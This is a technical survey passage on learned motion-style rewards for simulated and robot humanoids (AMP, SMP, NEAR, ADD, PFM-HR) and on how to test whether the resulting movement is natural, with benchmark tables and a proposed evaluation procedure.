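The exponential gives more weight to latents near $z_1$. The factor $w_c$ increases when a discriminator rates $a_2$ as unlike the expert's actions.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the policy could track clips through its latents. The joint errors are presumably in millimeters. They also ran the policy 1,000 times on random latents and counted how often the character stayed upright for ten seconds.

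| Latent space | Clips tracked | Joint error | No fall with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, bell-shaped distribution | 99.8% | 33.7 | 10.2% |
| Discrete codes | 99.0% | 36.9 | 12.4% |
| Sphere, copying the expert only | 100.0% | 31.5 | 0.1% |
| SLMP | 100.0% | 31.7 | 99.8% |

The sphere by itself was the least stable option under random latents. ASE's low-level policy can handle them because it trains on them, not because they lie on a sphere. The result for discrete codes does not apply directly to NCP, because Tan and colleagues sampled the latents uniformly, while NCP uses its prior to choose codes that suit the current state.

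Two points on SLMP's sphere are at most 2 apart, so the exponential never falls below 0.82. The loss therefore pulls the actions for nearly all latents toward the expert's current action with similar strength. This could explain why so few random latents cause a fall, but it could also make the skills less distinct. The copying loss counteracts this for the latents the encoder uses.

Survival also does not measure variety or naturalness. In Tan and colleagues' visual comparison, SLMP produced varied punches, kicks and footwork, while ASE stayed upright but mostly repeated small arm swings. One would expect such swings from a policy that satisfied the encoder with minor differences in movement. However, they report no numerical measure of diversity.

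In fights between two simulated characters, SLMP's results depended heavily on the task reward. With detailed rewards for facing the opponent, staying close, moving and making contact, the fighters often stood near each other without striking properly. Adding an AMP reward made the movement more realistic but led to repetitive punching. With rewards only for hits and knockdowns, the fighters learned varied attacks, evasions and counterattacks.

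All three versions used the same pretrained skills, so a low-level policy that moves well does not prevent a high-level policy from exploiting its task reward. The fighters could easily collect the detailed rewards by standing face to face, and each moment of this could look natural. Tan and colleagues repeated the fights with models of the G1 and the PM01, but only in simulation.

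## Replacing the discriminator with a different motion reward

ASE lets a developer reuse a policy on new tasks. Reusing only the reward would give developers more freedom, because they could train a separate policy for each task. AMP does not allow this because its discriminator has to keep training on each new policy's movement, so the developer needs the recordings every time. Some newer methods use a frozen prior, which is a reward that is trained once and then left unchanged. Others keep a discriminator but limit its role.

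### What a frozen discriminator rewards

The simplest frozen prior is an AMP discriminator that has stopped learning. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this as a baseline in *SMP*. They trained a policy and a discriminator together, then froze the discriminator and used it to train new policies on the same task. The character had to reach a target location in one of twelve styles from 100STYLE, a 20-hour motion dataset. They checked the results with a separate network trained to recognize the styles.

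Ordinary AMP achieved an average task return of 0.874 out of 1 and a style accuracy of 96.2%. With the frozen discriminator, the return was 0.771 and the style accuracy was 20.5%. In a style with the arms spread like an airplane's wings, the frozen version had a style accuracy of zero but earned a return of 0.871, slightly more than AMP's 0.867, so a developer watching only the task score would have missed the failure.

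Mu and colleagues also saw the frozen discriminator become less accurate as the new policies trained. They conclude that the policies were exploiting its errors, often with unnatural movement that still scored well. This is direct evidence that AMP depends on retraining the discriminator to correct such errors.

The formula for the best possible discriminator suggests why freezing the discriminator fails. If a transition appears in neither the recordings nor the original policy's movement, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so training doesn't determine the transition's score. A new policy can easily produce such transitions, and their scores stay uncorrected unless the discriminator is retrained.

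### Scoring movement by removing noise

Mu and colleagues' own method, Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Mu and colleagues published it in *ACM Transactions on Graphics* in 2026. The network learns from recordings alone, before any policy exists. The program takes ten frames of recorded motion, $x^0$, and mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$:

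$$x^i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,x^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $i$ runs from 1 to 50. As $i$ rises, $\bar\alpha_i$ shrinks, so less of the motion remains in the mixture of motion and noise. The network learns to predict the noise from this mixture.

During policy training, the network stays fixed. The program takes the character's last ten frames, adds noise at levels 8, 15 and 22, and compares the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon_i$ with the noise it actually added:

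$$r^{\text{SMP}}=\exp\left(-\frac{w_s}{3}\sum_{i\in\{8,15,22\}}\lVert\hat\epsilon_i-\epsilon_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The network has only learned to separate noise from human motion. If the character moves like the recordings, the predictions are accurate and the reward is close to 1. If it moves oddly, the network counts part of that motion as noise, so the predictions are less accurate and the reward falls. The constant $w_s$ was between 4 and 8 in the task experiments. With $w_s = 4$, an average error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.67 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.14.

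The three noise levels address different problems. With little noise, the error is very sensitive to jitter but unreliable for movement far from the recordings. Heavier noise gives more reliable guidance to a policy early in training but hides the details of the movement. When Mu and colleagues used one randomly chosen level at a time, characters learning a backflip tended to stand still or fall backward. A frozen reward can therefore also produce a policy that stands still if the reward is too noisy to learn from.

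The size of the error also differs between noise levels, so the program rescales each error by its running average. Without this step, the backflip's tracking error rose from 0.069 to 0.279. If the average follows the policy's latest movement, the same motion can earn different rewards at different times, even though the network is frozen.

The diffusion model can also generate starting poses, which removes the last need for the recordings. In tests on two tasks, these poses worked about as well as recorded ones. Some generated poses had intersecting body parts, which can make the simulation unstable.

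### SMP compared with AMP

SMP matched AMP's average style accuracy of 96.2% on the twelve styles and had a slightly higher task return, 0.879. AMP needed a separate discriminator and dataset for each style, while a single SMP model covered all twelve, using a label to select one.

The two methods also tied when imitating single clips. Over six motions, including a walk, a cartwheel and a backflip, both had an average error of 0.046, compared with 0.246 for the frozen discriminator. This measure includes pelvis position, so the errors can't be compared with those in the AMP paper. The six motions did not include the front flip that AMP turned into a shuffle, so it is unknown whether SMP would have learned it.

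The differences were larger when Mu and colleagues combined the priors with task rewards. The first three tasks used recordings of running from LAFAN1, and the last used three seconds of walking, jogging and running. The table gives the task returns.

| Task | No motion prior | AMP | Frozen AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Target location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
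| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

In the dodging task, the ball traveled at 20 to 25 m/s and gave the character less than half a second to react. With SMP, the character learned to jump and duck, although the recordings showed only running. AMP failed at the task, and Mu and colleagues suggest this was because its training becomes unstable when a task needs movement far from the recordings. AMP-based policies did learn to dodge in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, but the balls were slower and the training data included clips of people dodging.

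A higher task return does not show that SMP is a better guard against unnatural movement. A more lenient style reward would also raise the return, and a reward that allows jumps missing from the recordings might also allow worse movement. The reward weights also differed, with AMP's task and style rewards weighted equally and SMP's weighted 0.6 and 1.2 for dodging. The evidence of natural movement in these four tasks is visual, whereas the style experiment had an independent check.

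In that check, SMP also did poorly on the skipping style. Its accuracy was 64.6% and varied widely between runs, compared with 98.5% for AMP, although its task return was still high at 0.891. The policies may have found movement that the frozen model wrongly accepted, or the style label may have been too weak to keep them skipping. The accuracy figure alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. AMP did poorly on a different style, walking with the hands between the legs, where its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 97.8% for SMP.

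SMP does not prevent mode collapse, and Mu and colleagues report that the problem worsens as the dataset grows. Because its reward is frozen, SMP lacks even AMP's modest protection against collapse. It scores each ten-frame window separately, so if the recordings include people standing still, a policy can keep earning a high reward for standing still. The reward is also never negative, so, like AMP's, it includes a bonus for staying upright.

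For a task in which a character carries a box, Mu and colleagues limited the style reward directly:

$$r=0.5\,r^G+0.5\min\big(r^{\text{SMP}},\ \max(r^G,\,0.3)\big)$$

Mu and colleagues limit how much reward a character can collect from the prior. A character that walks naturally but ignores the box can collect at most 0.3 before weighting, and the limit rises as it does better at the task. They introduced the limit because recordings of people handling objects are often inaccurate, but it also discourages policies from collecting style reward while neglecting the task. The character succeeded in 99.7% of trials.

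Training with SMP takes longer than with AMP because the diffusion model has to score every step. One policy took 11.5 hours with SMP, compared with 6.2 with AMP. The finished policies run equally fast. Mu and colleagues used SMP to train a physical G1 to walk, recover from pushes and perform a spin kick.

### A smooth score that rises toward the recordings

*Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) addresses saturation, which leaves a policy's attempts early in training with nearly equal rewards. NEAR uses a frozen network to give each transition a score, called its energy, that rises smoothly as transitions get closer to the recorded motions.

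To train the network, the program shifts recorded transitions by random amounts with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network learns a score whose slope at each shifted point leads back toward the original. If the recordings contained only one transition $x$, the ideal score for another transition $x'$ would be, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This score keeps rising as the policy's motion gets closer to the recordings, however far away it starts. In practice, though, the network is reliable only within the range that the noise covers. A large $\sigma$ covers clumsy early movement but blurs the target, while a small $\sigma$ describes the recordings precisely.

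NEAR therefore starts with the largest $\sigma$. It switches to a smaller one when the policy's average score has risen by a set percentage, and switches back if the score falls by the same percentage. The reward therefore changes with the policy's progress, even though the network never learns from the policy.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six kinds of motion, with five training runs each. The table shows the average pose error (lower is better) and a measure of smoothness (closer to the recording is better).

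| Motion | Clips | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
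| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR had lower pose error than AMP only for running, and the difference was smaller than the variation between NEAR's repeated runs. NEAR came closer than AMP to the recordings' smoothness on four of the six motions. One measure is not enough to compare the methods, because on the mummy walk NEAR matched the recording's smoothness almost exactly, but its poses were much further from the recording than AMP's.

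With a task reward added, NEAR had higher average returns than AMP for reaching a target while walking (2.75 against 2.23) and while running (1.74 against −0.15). When the character had to reach a target and punch it, AMP had the higher average (3.85 against 3.60), and NEAR's results varied much more between runs.

NEAR did worst with single clips. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modeling a whole distribution from so little data, while AMP's discriminator only has to separate two sets of samples. SMP's prior is also frozen, yet it matched AMP on single clips. This may be partly because SMP scores ten frames at several noise levels, while NEAR scores a single transition at one level at a time.

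Another problem is that the return often dropped after $\sigma$ changed, probably because some of the policy's movement fell outside the range where the new score was reliable. Keeping $\sigma$ fixed gave similar pose errors for walking and running, but raised the error for the crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38.

Diwan and colleagues found another weakness, which they attribute to AMP as well. If the recordings contain a movement and its reverse equally often, as when an arm goes up and comes down, the policy may settle on a poor solution. For example, it may rock between two poses, since each transition by itself resembles a recorded one.

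### Judging the error from a chosen frame

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a discriminator that learns throughout training but uses it for tracking. Its method, ADD, removes the need to set weights by hand in tracking rewards such as DeepMimic's. It also removes the freedom AMP gives a character to reorder or omit parts of a clip, which is a problem when an animator wants an exact copy.

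At each step, the program subtracts the features of the character's state $s_t$ from those of the frame $\hat s_t$ that it should match:

$$\Delta_t=\phi(\hat s_t)\ominus\phi(s_t)$$

The result is a list of errors in position, rotation and velocity. The discriminator learns to tell these errors from a perfect match, for which every entry is zero:

$$\max_D\ \log D(0)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(\Delta))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\lVert\nabla_\Delta D(\Delta)\rVert^2\big]$$

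In ADD, the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta_t))$. The discriminator's only positive example is the zero vector, which represents a perfect match. Without the gradient penalty, the discriminator could learn to score a perfect match 1 and everything else 0, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. ADD applies this penalty to the policy's errors, whereas AMP applies it to the recordings.

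With a fixed weighted sum, a policy can keep making the same error in a feature with a low weight, such as hand and foot positions in DeepMimic. If the character's feet always lag behind under ADD, the lag becomes a reliable sign of imperfect tracking, and further training should lower the reward for it. Zhang and colleagues report that ADD tracked agile and acrobatic clips on a simulated humanoid and a simulated Sony robot about as well as the best hand-designed rewards.

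ADD is harder to game than AMP, because standing still or performing only the easy parts of a clip produces large errors against the frame the character should be matching. But ADD needs such a frame at every moment, so another system would have to supply the whole sequence for an ADD character to walk to a target and punch it, as AMP's character did.

### A prior learned from unordered poses

*PFM-HR* (Gao, Gu et al., 2026) trains a prior on 60 million separate robot poses, then freezes it. The training uses no information about the order of the poses, so they don't have to come from continuous clips. In pose flow matching (PFM), a network learns to turn a noisy pose back into a clean one, and in doing so it also learns which joints tend to vary together.

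The prior scores the change between two consecutive poses. If $d$ is the direction of that change across all the joints, the score is

$$s=\lVert J\,d\rVert^2$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the network's clean pose estimate shifts when its noisy input shifts slightly. For an ideal network, $J$ is proportional to the covariance of the clean poses that could have produced the noisy one. The score is therefore high when the joints change together in a way that is common among similar poses.

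By itself, this score would be easy to exploit. Playing a forward step backward changes $d$ to $-d$ but leaves the score the same. The program also removes most information about the size of the change, so a small tremble in a common direction can score as well as a full stride.

Gao and colleagues avoid most of this risk by using the score only to reduce a tracking reward:

$$r=w^G r^G+w^T r^T r^P,\qquad e^{-0.5}\le r^P\le 1$$

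Here $r^T$ is the tracking reward. The factor $r^P$ stays at 1 unless the score falls below the 5th percentile of the reference clip's scores, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at the 1st percentile. A policy can avoid the reduction if the prior gives unnatural motion a high enough score, but it still earns reward only by following the clip. PFM-HR therefore aids tracking but does not replace AMP's style reward.

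In tests on nine simulated skills, ADD alone failed to learn a backflip and a vault called a double kong. It learned both when combined with either PFM-HR or PDF-HR, an older frozen prior that scores how far each pose is from recorded ones. Learning was fastest with PFM-HR on six skills and with PDF-HR on the other three. Final accuracy mostly differed little, so the main benefit was in finding difficult movements.

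### Tracking without a learned style reward

BeyondMimic, published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, takes the competing approach of tracking recorded motion closely. Gao and colleagues place it among recent trackers intended for diverse and previously unseen motions. They tested their prior using BeyondMimic's training and deployment procedure, so their results give an idea of how much a learned prior adds to a modern tracker. The table shows how many simulated samples the policies needed to reach an 80% success rate, defined as the average share of the clip they tracked without interruption.

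| Skill | BeyondMimic | BeyondMimic with PFM-HR |
|---|---|---|
| Spin kick | 332 million | 251 million |
| Kick combination | 400 million | 339 million |
| Cartwheel | 409 million | 283 million |
| Backflip | 443 million | 310 million |

The prior reduced the required training by 15% to 31%, and the resulting policies performed all four skills on a physical humanoid. But BeyondMimic also reached the threshold on every skill without a motion prior. A tracker may therefore not need a learned measure of naturalness when the robot has to reproduce known movements.

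A tracking reward is harder to exploit than a discriminator because it measures the distance from a known pose. The difficulty shifts to choosing the poses. Mu and colleagues describe systems in which a diffusion model plans a trajectory for the task and a tracking controller carries it out. The policy earns reward for following the plan, so it cannot improve its score by inventing a different style. However, most motion generators do not enforce physics and can produce plans that no body could follow, so a developer has to check both the plan and how well the robot follows it. AMP and SMP avoid the planner by letting the policy choose its own movement, but that freedom also lets it search for errors in the style reward.

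### A fixed target or one that learns

The table compares how these rewards respond to the policy and whether they need a frame to follow.

| Reward | Learns from the policy's mistakes | Needs a chosen frame |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | Yes | No |
| SMP | No | No |
| NEAR | No | No |
| ADD | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking with PFM-HR | No | Yes |

A frozen prior makes learning easier because the policy's target does not keep changing. Mu and colleagues suggest this is one reason SMP usually needed fewer samples than AMP. The reward is also easier to inspect. A developer can score examples of shuffling, trembling and standing still before training and expect those scores to hold, provided the reward has no scaling that changes with the policy. With AMP, such a check is valid only until the next discriminator update. A stable score would also make it practical to require a minimum style score, which is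 difficult with AMP because its scores change during training.

The drawback is that a frozen prior never learns from the policy's exploits, so more training can make the policy rely on them more.

Training with noise should make SMP and NEAR harder to exploit than a frozen discriminator. Their networks train on recorded motions with noise added in all directions, while a discriminator's examples of bad movement come from the policy it was trained with. But random noise mostly produces jittery, uncoordinated versions of good motion. A shuffling gait is smooth and coordinated, so it may not resemble anything in the training data, and its score could be too high or too low.

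None of these experiments deliberately searched for unnatural movement that scores well under a frozen diffusion or energy model. The best indirect evidence against widespread exploitation is that policies trained with SMP matched AMP's average accuracy under the style classifier. The poor result for skipping and NEAR's mummy walk are reasons for caution. A direct test would continue training long after the task return had leveled off and compare the frozen prior's score with an independent measure. If the score kept rising while the independent measure got worse, the policy would be exploiting the prior.

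Developers can also combine a frozen model with a part that learns. Mo and colleagues added their context adapter to SMP and left the diffusion model unchanged. Returns and learning speed improved on all five of their tasks, although the gains in return were generally smaller than with AMP. The adapter makes the reward more responsive to the task but does little to stop the policy from exploiting it. With AMP, the adapter also trains on the policy's movement, labeled as fake, but with SMP it learns only to remove noise from recorded motion, so its training never includes exploits as examples to reject. Zou and colleagues' flow-matched reward learns from the policy's latest movement, but its target is no longer fixed.

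## Testing whether the behavior is natural

Training optimizes the policy to increase whichever motion reward the developer chooses. A high final reward is therefore weak evidence of natural movement, because the policy can also increase it by exploiting errors in the reward. With AMP's least-squares reward, an average of 0.75 can mean either perfect imitation or a discriminator that has learned nothing.

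Task return has a similar problem, although *Humanoid Factors* (2026) reports that developers still evaluate humanoids mainly by task completion. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a simulated humanoid to walk. After 2.6 million steps, policies trained with Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward, had the highest average return, 879, compared with 667 for policies trained with PPO on an ordinary walking reward. But the Eureka policies did not walk forward. After further training, they still swung their legs in place, ended each episode within 3 mm of where they started, and collected a bonus for staying up. They earned less per step than the PPO policies (about 4.7 compared with 5.3), but their episodes lasted longer.

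Survival time is no more reliable, since the G1 policy that stood still never fell. A developer needs measures that were not used in training, and each of these misses some kinds of unnatural behavior.

### Pose error after time alignment

Peng and colleagues tested how closely AMP reproduces single clips by averaging the distance between matching joints:

$$e_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big\lVert (x_t^j-x_t^{\text{root}})-(\hat x_t^j-\hat x_t^{\text{root}})\big\rVert_2$$

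Here $x_t^j$ is the position of joint $j$ at time $t$, $x_t^{\text{root}}$ is the position of the pelvis, and $N$ is the number of joints. The hats mark the reference motion.

An AMP character is not synchronized with the reference clip, so it may make the right movement slightly early or late. Dynamic time warping corrects for this before the comparison. It pairs the frames of the two motions in order and picks the pairing with the smallest total pose error. One frame can pair with several frames of the other motion. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of measure matched people's sense of similarity better than alternatives.

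The table gives the humanoid's average error in meters, leaving out the front flip. Each figure covers three training runs, with 32 episodes per run.

| Motion | Clip length | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.30 s | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Jog | 0.83 s | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Run | 0.80 s | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Zombie walk | 1.68 s | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Crawl | 2.93 s | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Dance | 1.62 s | 0.038 | 0.055 |
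| Jump | 1.77 s | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Roll | 2.02 s | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| Cartwheel | 2.72 s | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Spin-kick | 1.28 s | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| Backflip | 1.75 s | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Spin | 1.00 s | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Sideflip | 2.44 s | 0.191 | 0.124 |

AMP had a lower error than tracking only on the spin and the sideflip. The spin result is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.016 is smaller than the reported variation in tracking's error, 0.022. On the sideflip, the difference of 0.067 was larger than the variation, 0.043. Peng and colleagues do not explain these two results. For most of the other motions, AMP's joints were only one to five centimeters further from the recording than tracking's, which many viewers might not notice.

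Pose error detects wrong postures and missing limb movements. But time warping removes differences in tempo, and subtracting the pelvis position removes the body's travel, so a character running on the spot could match a running clip. Trembling also has little effect on pose error. If a joint shakes by 5 mm ten times per second, the shaking adds at most 0.005 m to that joint's error, yet the joint's peak acceleration is about 20 m/s², twice that of gravity.

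### Speed, range of motion and effort

Simple physical quantities fill some of these gaps without requiring a frame-by-frame match. Zou and colleagues measured joint excursion, the range through which the hips, knees and ankles swing. For each second of movement, they took the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of each joint's angle, which ignores brief spikes. They then compared the average with that of the walking clip.

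Excursion is hard to interpret without speed, since one variant of the transport reward produced a policy that moved its legs 67% as much as the clip while drifting backward at 0.02 m/s. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. The AMP policy that started from the clip had 104% of the clip's excursion, but its joint ranges differed from the clip's by an average of 9.4 degrees.

Speed comparisons also depend on the period measured. One policy was 2.3 times as fast as another in the second half of each episode, but it traveled only 1.2 times as far over whole episodes.

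Joint acceleration and mechanical power (torque times joint velocity, summed over the joints) reveal shaking that pose error misses. Lower values are not always more natural, because a robot standing motionless would score lower than one moving naturally. In the *PhySA* experiments, a module that penalized fast joints made the movement smoother, mainly because the policy held most joints nearly still and moved only a few. A developer should therefore try to match the recording's smoothness rather than minimize these values. Motion capture contains no torques, so mechanical power has to be compared with that of another policy moving at the same speed.

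These figures also depend on the simulator. When Fu and colleagues retrained policies with a coarser physics time step, joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. Contact measures, such as foot sliding and impact force, reveal faults that joint angles do not. But energy and contact measures can both miss an odd posture.

### Comparing whole collections of movement

When a policy can draw on dozens of clips, a developer can compare all of its movement with all of the recordings. The Fréchet distance, a common choice, summarizes each collection by the average and spread of its features. With a single feature, the squared distance is

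$$d^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose that half of the recordings show walking at 1 m/s and half show running at 3 m/s, so the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A policy whose speeds form a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation gets a perfect distance of zero, although it mostly moves at speeds that no recording shows. *NextMotionQA* (2026) states that such measures correlate only weakly with human perception, though it concerns motion generated from text, not physical simulation.

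Zou and colleagues used an optimal-transport distance, which avoids this error by comparing individual pieces of movement. It still gave the same value, 0.285, for a policy that walked at 0.338 m/s and one that walked at 0.147 m/s. The AMP policy that stood still scored 0.424, closer to the walking clip than the policy that moved its legs without getting anywhere, which scored 0.526. Zou and colleagues advise reading the distance alongside measures of gait.

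Coverage is the share of recorded movement that has a close match in the policy's movement. It detects mode collapse but not odd movement that the policy adds. Detecting those additions requires a second measure, the share of the policy's movement that has a close match in the recordings. Both measures need a cutoff for what counts as close. A reasonable cutoff is the distance within which 95% of the pieces in clips kept out of training have a match in the training clips.

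### Ratings by people

Naturalness is partly a judgment about appearance, so people eventually have to watch the movement. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 students compared two controllers for a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. Puppeteer, which the paper introduces, uses a low-level network trained to track motion capture, while TD-MPC2 learned each task from reward alone. Each student watched ten pairs of clips, each clip about ten seconds long, in random order. There were two pairs per task, and the five tasks included jumping over hurdles and climbing stairs. For each pair, the students chose the clip that looked more "natural" and "human-like", or called the two equal.

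Viewers preferred Puppeteer in 449 of the 460 answers (97.6%), rated the clips equal in nine and preferred TD-MPC2 in two. They apparently all judged the same ten pairs, so the result is stronger evidence of how viewers react than of how the controllers behave across many episodes. The study also included no recordings of real human movement, so it doesn't show how close Puppeteer came to moving like a person.

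On the stairs, TD-MPC2 earned a higher task return than Puppeteer by rolling up them, yet 86 of 92 viewer answers favored Puppeteer. Two other automatic measures, reported for the hurdles, also favored Puppeteer. Its episodes lasted 101 steps on average during training, compared with 71 for TD-MPC2, and its torso was 10 cm higher at the end of training. This is weak evidence that the two measures capture naturalness, because it covers only two controllers on one task, and a humanoid standing still would do well on both measures.

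*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) provides the closest comparison to AMP. Its method, FB-CPR, uses a discriminator to keep a general-purpose policy close to recorded motion. Fifty people compared it with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. When the humanoid had to reach a goal pose, they found FB-CPR more human-like in 69% of comparisons and TD3 in 6%, even though TD3 succeeded more often.

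People can also tell different qualities apart. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023), 51 people rated three gaits of a humanoid robot on a five-point scale. The median ratings for natural movement were 4.0, 3.6 and 2.3, and a gait trained on reference trajectories was rated highest. For coordination between the legs and upper body, the top two gaits were nearly level, at 3.6 and 3.4. A single question about quality would not have shown this difference.

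Other studies suggest ways to make ratings more reliable. *LYRIC* (2026) asked separately about naturalness and fidelity to the reference, let participants answer "neither", shuffled the method labels and included attention checks. *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025) showed each movement from three viewpoints. Comparison with real recordings is a stricter test. *Animating Human Athletics*, an animation paper from the 1990s, proposed showing recorded and simulated movement on the same body model and asking whether viewers sometimes find the simulation more natural. It cautioned that viewers may still recognize motion capture by its noise, sliding feet or limbs that seem to change length.

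Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, would be cheaper judges than people. Fu and colleagues had four of them score about 100 clips of a simulated humanoid. All four gave jerkier movement higher marks for appearance, with an average correlation of 0.66. The clips came from only two training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of this correlation, and no people rated the clips for comparison. In *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked three systems in the same order for naturalness, but those systems generated videos of four-legged robots. Developers who want to use such a model should first compare its ratings with people's ratings on clips of their own robot.

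### A second simulator and the real robot

A policy can depend on details of one simulator, so running it in another is an easy check before trying it on hardware. Fu and colleagues' main training run had 59.5% lower joint acceleration than a baseline in the simulator MuJoCo, but only 2.2% lower in a second simulator, IsaacLab, with the same body and task. The 2.2% difference could easily be chance.

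Testing on a real robot gives the strongest evidence that a movement does not depend on simulated physics. It also reveals delays, heat and wear that a simulator may leave out. Hardware tests are less useful for judging style, since a robot can shuffle in a laboratory as well as in a simulation. They also tend to include few trials. In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, the robot avoided 22 of 30 balls, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 86%.

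### A test procedure

The following order puts the automatic tests first, so that people spend their time on the episodes most likely to show a fault.

1. Hold out clips before training. These should be whole clips, because neighboring frames of one clip are nearly identical. After training, compare the discriminator's scores for the training clips and the held-out clips.
2. Fix the policy, then train a fresh discriminator to tell its movement from the training clips. Test it on the held-out clips and on new episodes. On the same episodes, measure coverage, speed, joint excursion and contacts.
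3. Vary the starting poses. Include poses from the clips, the robot's normal standing pose, and poses after a push.
4. Push the task outside the data, for example with speeds above those in the fastest clip.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run.
6. Watch the worst episodes, including those with the lowest scores from the fresh discriminator. Then have people compare a random sample with the recordings.

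The fresh discriminator is useful because the policy never could exploit it during training. It should still differ from the one used in training, or it may miss the same flaws. Li and colleagues note that discriminators typically receive two to eight frames, so the fresh one could instead receive a full second of movement, along with pelvis height and foot contacts.

Its accuracy has a direct meaning. If half of the test samples come from each source and the discriminator classifies a share $A$ of them correctly, then the two distributions differ by at least

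$$\text{TV}\ge 2A-1$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the smallest share of the policy's movement that would have to change for the distributions to match. A discriminator with 50% accuracy does no better than chance. If its accuracy is 80%, at least 60% of the movement would have to change, apart from sampling error.

A discriminator can reach high accuracy by detecting measurement noise or a retargeting error rather than unnatural movement. A second discriminator, trained to tell the training clips from other recordings, gives a baseline. Accuracy can also be low despite mode collapse. If a policy drops a behavior that makes up 5% of the recordings and matches everything else, even the best possible discriminator reaches only 52.5% accuracy, so the second step also includes coverage.

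A policy that usually moves well can still move unnaturally from some starting poses. In *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 116 people strongly preferred a robot policy trained with an imitation reward, but that policy could move jerkily when it started far from the recorded motion.

The *PhySA* result shows why one training run is not enough. The 59.5% reduction came from a single run, and when Fu and colleagues trained three more from scratch, the average reduction was 7.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Tests within a run can also miss rare faults. A fault that never appears in 1,000 test episodes may still occur in up to about 0.3% of episodes overall.

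### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer uses AMP to train a humanoid to follow speed commands of up to 2.5 m/s. The recordings are 95% walking and 5% jogging. At the end of training, the average style reward is 0.73, the task return is 0.91 out of 1, and 99.8% of episodes end without a fall. The tests give these results:

| Test | Failure it can expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for held-out clips | Discriminator overfitting | 0.03, compared with 0.06 for training clips |
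| Fresh discriminator | Discriminator exploitation | 68% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53% |
| Coverage | Mode collapse | 94% of walking, 3% of jogging |
| Standing start | Survival without imitation | No step in 120 of 1,000 episodes |
| Command of 3.5 m/s | Task reward outweighing style | 3.1 m/s, with four times the joint acceleration of the jogging clips |
| Two more training runs | A result that depends on luck | No step in 0 and 610 of 1,000 episodes |
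| The 20 worst episodes | Rare faults hidden by averages | The robot drags a foot after sharp turns in 13 |

The discriminator gives the two sets of clips similar scores, so it has not overfitted much. But the fresh discriminator's accuracy implies that at least 36% of the movement would have to change. The missing jogging would account for only about 5%, so the developer looks at the one-second windows that the fresh discriminator rejected most confidently. They show a limp, which the two-frame discriminator used in training could not detect.

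The other failures need different remedies. The developer can sample the jogging clips more often, add clips of people taking a first step and making sharp turns, and limit commands to 2.5 m/s. A longer discriminator window may remove the limp. The developer should train several more policies after making these changes, because the ability to start walking varies so much between runs.

The new policies also need a fresh set of held-out clips. The developer has used the first set to decide what to change, so a good result on it would no longer be independent evidence.
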